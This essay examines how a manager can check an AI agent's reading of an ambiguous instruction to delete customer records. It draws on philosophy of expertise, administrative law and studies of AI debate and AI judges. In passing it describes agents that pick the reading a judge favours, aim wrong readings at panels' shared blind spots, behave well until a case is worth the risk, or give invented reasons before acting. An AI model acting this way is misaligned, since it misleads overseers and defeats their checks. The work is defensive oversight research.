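She may not find out what the agent thinks, either. In some sessions, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's belief, then let the model choose which side to defend. In one, a model that put duty ahead of retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. An agent that knows the manager dislikes paying for storage could choose its reading in the same way, before it writes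 any argument. If the policy settles the question, she can catch this by checking the policy. In the case of the customer who orders every second Christmas, competent people also defend the reading she would like, and nothing in the argument would show that the agent chose it to please her.

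## Ways to weigh a reading that do not depend on who argues better

If the manager can't tell from the agent's argument whether the agent chose its reading to please her, she needs evidence from somewhere else. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which someone who doesn't know a subject must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls it the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to set them against an expert's, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding.

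Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described this kind of trust as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes have good reasons for it, and compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help a novice judge experts in the same way: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (which include degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

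### What eloquence can supply

Goldman doubts that an expert's arguments can directly help a novice much, because most of their premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The arguments may help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. But she is then judging by performance, and Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The warning also applies to an AI system trained to win a judge's approval, since that training amounts to heavy coaching.

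Jackson's factors in *Skidmore* overlap with Goldman's list only in part.

| Goldman's source | Nearest *Skidmore* factor | What an eloquent AI can supply by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Thoroughness, valid reasoning | Nearly everything except the truth of premises the overseer can check |
| Agreement of other experts | None | More copies of its own opinion |
| Appraisals by others | Specialised experience | A claim to be experienced |
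| Interests and biases | None | Assurances |
| Track record | Consistency with earlier and later statements | Its own account of its record |

Jackson also counted whatever else gives a ruling power to persuade, which leaves room for the two sources he didn't name. Consistency is a weak substitute for a track record because an interpreter can give the same wrong reading every month.

Interests are often the easiest of these for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. For an AI interpreter, the equivalent fact is what its developer rewarded. The forum post *When does debate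 help a weak judge?* gives the example of an expert whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a non-expert, and who therefore has every incentive to be as persuasive as possible. The manager could ask the developer whether it trained the agent on approvals, and the answer would change p, her starting probability that the agent is right.

### Writing down a reading first

Unlike Goldman's novice, the manager can usually form a view of her own, and if she writes it down before the agent presents its case, the agent's skill can't affect it. Suppose the retention policy has two possible readings, and after fifteen minutes with it she picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, her choice will match 60 per cent of its right readings and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. A match therefore works like an acceptance with a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, and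 raises her confidence in the agent's reading from 0.70 to 0.78.

That is a small gain, but it leaves her above the 0.72 she could justify after reading the best of ten drafts, and a more skilful agent can't shrink it. She would have to be right roughly 79 per cent of the time unaided to reach the 90 per cent certainty she needs for a deletion.

In this example they disagree in 46 per cent of cases. When they do, the agent is still more likely to be right than she is, with a probability of 0.61, so she shouldn't simply prefer her own reading, but she can use the disagreement to decide where to look harder. Her note also helps her see how the argument affected her view. If she changes her mind because the agent pointed to a clause she had missed, she can check it in the policy. She has less reason to trust the change if she can't say which sentence persuaded her.

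Writing down her own reading of every instruction first takes time that delegation was supposed to save, so she may do it only for a sample or for risky actions. It also protects her only on questions she can at least partly answer, as with the AI judge in Zhou's experiment that committed to its own answer first. Rahman and colleagues warn that evaluators' own beliefs and biases can impair their judgment. A manager who thinks of dormant accounts as clutter would write down the broad reading, and a match with the agent's reading would then be very weak evidence. She should also hide her note from the agent, which might otherwise agree with it to please her.

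### Asking the person who gave the instruction

When the doubt is about what the operations director meant, the director's answer is better evidence than any argument. Asking interrupts the director, but the manager can work out roughly when it is worthwhile. If a needless refusal is a loss of 1, a wrong deletion is a loss of 9, and P is her confidence in the broad reading, then refusing loses P on average and deleting loses 9(1 − P). A reliable answer from the director saves whichever loss is smaller, which is 0.3 when P is 0.3, 0.9 when P is 0.9, and only 0.18 when P is 0.98. Asking is therefore most valuable when the agent has brought her just to the point of approving.

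If the agent drafts the question, its skill at arguing can influence the director's answer through the wording. The director may receive "Should we go on paying to store 4,096 accounts that nobody uses?" The manager does better to send a dozen real accounts that the two readings treat differently and ask which ones the director wants to keep. Too many questions would also wear the director out, and people in the study of permission policies approved many overreaching actions even when the system asked them.

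### Keeping score

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, but a novice who could grade an expert's past answers would hardly seem to need the expert. He answers that a question can be esoteric at one time and easy to settle at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a mechanic has fixed it. If a person is repeatedly right about things that nobody else could have known at the time, the novice can conclude that the person has some expertise, without understanding what it consists of.

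An agent's readings are easy to grade once the director has said what she meant, so the company could keep a record of the results. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research an expert witness, but the company already has the material it needs to check its agent. The record has to be fairly long to show how reliable the agent is. If the agent has read 27 of 30 instructions correctly, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 98 per cent. If its true rate were 90 per cent or lower, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 29 readings right in a row.

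Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Goldman points out that many expert questions, such as which of tens of thousands of drugs to choose, have too many possible answers for anyone to keep guessing right. But when an instruction has two readings, a random guess would be right half the time. The company can make the test harder to guess by having the agent predict, for each account, whether the director would keep it.

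A ledger mainly improves p. If the record justifies a p of 0.95, the manager can approve a deletion without reading the argument, and she can defend her reason for deferring to the source. In Jones and colleagues' study, only people who learned the right answer after each conversation could tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

The record can still mislead her. A customer whose record was wrongly deleted will complain, but a record that should have been deleted goes unnoticed, and nobody learns whether the readings she rejected were right. The company would need to score a random sample that includes the rejected readings. The director may also come to remember meaning whatever the agent did, so she should write down her intention before she hears how it acted. A good record on routine invoices is weak evidence about seasonal customers, and a new version of the agent starts with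 no record. A system with its own agenda might behave well until a case was worth the risk. And where competent readers disagree about the meaning, as they do about the customer who orders every second Christmas, the agent's reading can't be scored.

### Testing the overseer

The ledger measures the agent. To learn her own acceptance rates, the manager needs readings whose correctness somebody else already knows. A colleague could plant these in her queue, some right and some wrong, each with an argument by the same agent, and count what she approves. (Her approval of a planted reading must obviously not delete anything.)

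Suppose the overseer accepts 40 of 50 right readings and 10 of 50 wrong ones. This is the 80/20 pattern, in which she accepts right readings 4 times as often as wrong ones. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 7.1, so her acceptance of a reading might justify a confidence as low as 0.84 or as high as 0.94. She needs 0.90 before a deletion, so even a hundred test cases are too few to show whether her approval is enough.

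People also change their verdicts for no reason, and the count should allow for that. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests AI judges by breaking a response on purpose and checking whether the verdict changes. If a judge misses a share b of the flaws, and chance flips a share r of its verdicts, the verdict will stay the same in b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r of cases. Suppose the manager contradicts herself on 10 per cent of unchanged readings, and still approves 26 per cent of the readings she had approved after a colleague plants a flaw in them. She then misses 20 per cent of the flaws (b = 0.20), and chance accounts for the difference.

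The rate of accepting wrong answers has to be kept separate from the rate of rejecting right ones, because a single accuracy figure combines the two. Wrong acceptances do the manager more harm, and they made up roughly 60 to 65 per cent of the errors among the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges.

The manager can also use a test to choose a judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI systems using AI judges. Where a judge's preferences matched those of human voters, 25 verdicts on a pair of systems were almost always enough to rank them, provided that people saw a clear difference between the two. With the other judges, a quarter or more of the pairs never reached a settled ranking, even with more verdicts from the same judge. The researchers recommend using a small set of human-labelled cases to choose a judge for the task.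 Irving and colleagues suggested in their debate proposal that it may be enough to know which questions people can't confidently judge. If the manager's b is 0.05 on retention periods and 0.50 on the meaning of ordinary words, she can keep approving readings about retention periods and send those about ordinary words to someone else.

Planted readings could also show whether training or a checklist helps. Liu and colleagues, who ran the detective debates, propose making judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict, as researchers have recommended for courtroom judges. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI debates.

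The test can't cover errors that nobody thought to plant, such as a flaw hidden in a thirty-step argument. It may also overstate how well she spots wrong readings. The agent has to argue for readings it thinks are wrong, and the models in Carro and colleagues' study of opinion questions did that less persuasively than they defended their own beliefs. She will also probably be more careful than usual if she suspects a test. The result is out of date as soon as the agent improves.

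### What a panel adds

The manager could ask other people, or other AI systems, whether they accept the reading. Goldman is wary of relying on how many people agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them adds no evidence, and a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Goldman proves with Bayes' rule that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, given that the earlier expert already believes it. She needn't be wholly independent of him, as long as she would sometimes have caught his mistake.

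In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that relying on how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. It might fail, for example, because people choose their gurus. If some followers are good at recognising who knows the subject, the size of the following is evidence of the guru's expertise.

AI judges can make the same mistakes even when none of them defers to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula divides ten by 1 + 9 × 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompts didn't remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether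 one sentence follows from another, a task rather like interpreting an instruction, and found that together they provided about two independent votes.

An average like this understates the danger when people tend to accept the same wrong readings. Suppose five people each accept 20 per cent of wrong readings. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will accept only about 6 per cent. Now suppose they share a blind spot, and each accepts 70 per cent of one quarter of the wrong readings and hardly any of the rest. Each person still accepts 20 per cent overall, but the majority now accepts 21 per cent. An agent that learned to aim all its wrong readings at the blind spot would get 70 per cent of them past one member and 84 per cent past the panel.

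In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's systematic errors. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy, which help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify an error they share. The institute's earlier *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. So a panel whose members are accurate on average can still fail on a particular reading. It will probably accept a wrong reading if most of its members are each more likely than not to accept it, and adding similar members makes that failure more likely.

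In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model was confidently wrong in 83 cases, and the median verdict of three large language models matched its answer in 82 of them. None of the study's panels reliably beat its best member. The 82 matches are some evidence that models share errors, but wrong answer labels could also explain them, since a set of cases picked for disagreeing with the labels will contain most of the mislabelled ones.

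In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed with each other on how comprehensive the reasoning was much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance), but their scores followed the human consensus only weakly. The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". This is a fair warning, though the human annotators agreed so little that their consensus is a poor standard.

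A useful panel for the customer records would have members who know different things. The manager's office colleagues probably dislike storage costs as much as she does. The head of sales, the company's lawyer and somebody who takes telephone orders would each catch different mistakes, but the panel would take three people's time for one instruction.

### Procedure in place of expertise

Courts have always had to oversee government agencies that know more than the courts do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what people who may soon delegate AI governance to AI systems can learn from this experience. Legislatures face the same problem, and agencies' preferences can also drift from the purpose the legislature gave them. Administrative law deals with both problems partly through process. A judge who can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer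 can still check whether it gave reasons, considered the whole record of evidence and heard from the people affected. Under a rule that Caputo traces to a 1947 Supreme Court decision, the agency must also give its true reasons for acting and may not invent plausible ones afterwards.

The requirement to consider the whole record would help the manager interpret the agent's silence about the retention policy, which was weak evidence because the agent might never have opened the policy. If the company's software logs every document the agent opens, she can check. Assuming the agent would have cited the policy if it supported the broad reading, opening it and not citing it means that it favours the narrow one. If the log shows that the agent never opened the policy, she can return the reading without considering it. The software has to keep the log because the agent's own list of what it read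 would be another unverified claim.

Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite public comments, which Caputo values partly because the people affected know things the agency doesn't. The company could similarly email the 4,096 account holders before it deletes anything, so that the customer who orders every second Christmas can speak for himself. Some people won't read the email, so the company shouldn't count silence as consent.

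Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and it covers governance decisions, not everyday instructions. Procedure works on agencies partly because following it is laborious, but an AI can produce a complete-looking record with almost no effort, perhaps one too long to read. Verifying that the stated reasons are the true ones is also hard. A court can refuse to hear a justification that an agency first offers in litigation, but an AI can write a convincing false reason before it acts. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and monitoring of its written reasoning could eventually offer a better guarantee than courts get from human officials. Much work remains, since the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on an approval-trained model did little better than chance. The analogy is also imperfect because an official who misleads a court can lose her career,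 while AI systems, according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*, aren't subject to the social norms and institutional structures that constrain people.

### When nobody can undo the action

Under *Skidmore*, the weight a reading gets does not depend on how much harm would follow if it were wrong. Caputo describes two parts of administrative law that do consider the stakes. Some powers may be too important to delegate at all, and on "major questions" the Supreme Court requires Congress to be extremely explicit before an agency may act. Caputo would similarly keep people in charge of matters like the military use of autonomous AI, and require human sign-off on very large shifts even in areas where delegation is reasonable.

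This suggests that an AI interpreter's persuasiveness alone could justify a reading only if the company can reverse its effects. For a permanent action, the overseer would also need evidence that doesn't depend on how well the AI argues, such as the director's confirmation or a clause she has read herself. A vague instruction would then never authorise a permanent step. "Remove customer records" would allow the agent to move them to an archive, but the agent would need a clearer order to destroy them.

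Archiving accounts instead of deleting them lowers the confidence the manager needs to approve a removal. If a wrong removal is L times as bad as a needless refusal, she should approve only when her confidence exceeds L/(L + 1), which is 0.90 for a deletion nine times as bad. If the company can restore archived accounts so easily that the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 0.50, and her confidence already exceeds that before the agent argues. The company must keep the archive long enough for mistakes to surface, so thirty days would be too short for a customer who orders every two years.

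A cap has drawbacks, since archived records still take up storage, can leak, and may include some that privacy law requires the company to destroy. The cap also needs a fixed list of what counts as permanent, because if the agent decides that, it has another reading to argue for. The company should count total deletions as well, because 4,096 separate deletions could each look too small to need approval.

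### What the reasons are still good for

The agent should still give reasons along with its reading and its record, because reasons have uses that don't depend on convincing the overseer. Reasons can also do harm. In Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved people further from the truth because the explanations were convincing.

The agent's arguments give the manager specific claims to check, which a bare verdict would not. For example, one call to the sales office might refute the claim that "no other department uses these records". If, for illustration, an agent made a false claim in 10 per cent of its arguments for right readings and 40 per cent of its arguments for wrong ones, finding one false claim would lower the manager's confidence in the reading from 0.70 to 0.37, however much she had liked the rest of the argument.

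Reasons also give other people something they can respond to. A customer who hears only that the company is closing his account can do little except complain. If he learns that the reason is a year of inactivity, he can reply that he orders by telephone. When something goes wrong, a reason recorded at the time helps the company find out whether the agent misread the policy or never opened it, and whether the manager approved a claim she could have checked in a minute. The company can then correct the agent or its own procedures, and it knows who owes the customer an apology.

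The manager should therefore keep asking for reasons, and treat them as a list of claims to check after she has written down her own reading.

### The customer records again

She spends a quarter of an hour reading the retention policy and writes down that the instruction covers closed accounts past the retention period. The agent then presents the broad reading. She can see in the log that the agent opened the policy, but it doesn't mention section 4 in its argument. She has two reasons to doubt the broad reading, and neither depends on how well the agent writes.

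She sends the director twelve accounts on which the two readings differ. The director wants to delete the closed accounts and keep the dormant ones whose owners order by telephone. She says she has never thought about people who order every second Christmas. Her answers settle most of the 4,096. The ledger records the agent's reading as wrong, and next month's archive request will start from a slightly lower p.

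Section 4 still protects customers who order "regularly", and the lawyer and the head of sales still disagree about what that means. The manager can't settle which of them is right with a score, a planted test or a panel. She can choose a step that the company can reverse, record the agent's reasons and her own, and give the customer a chance to object. The company archives his account and emails him to ask whether he wants to keep it.
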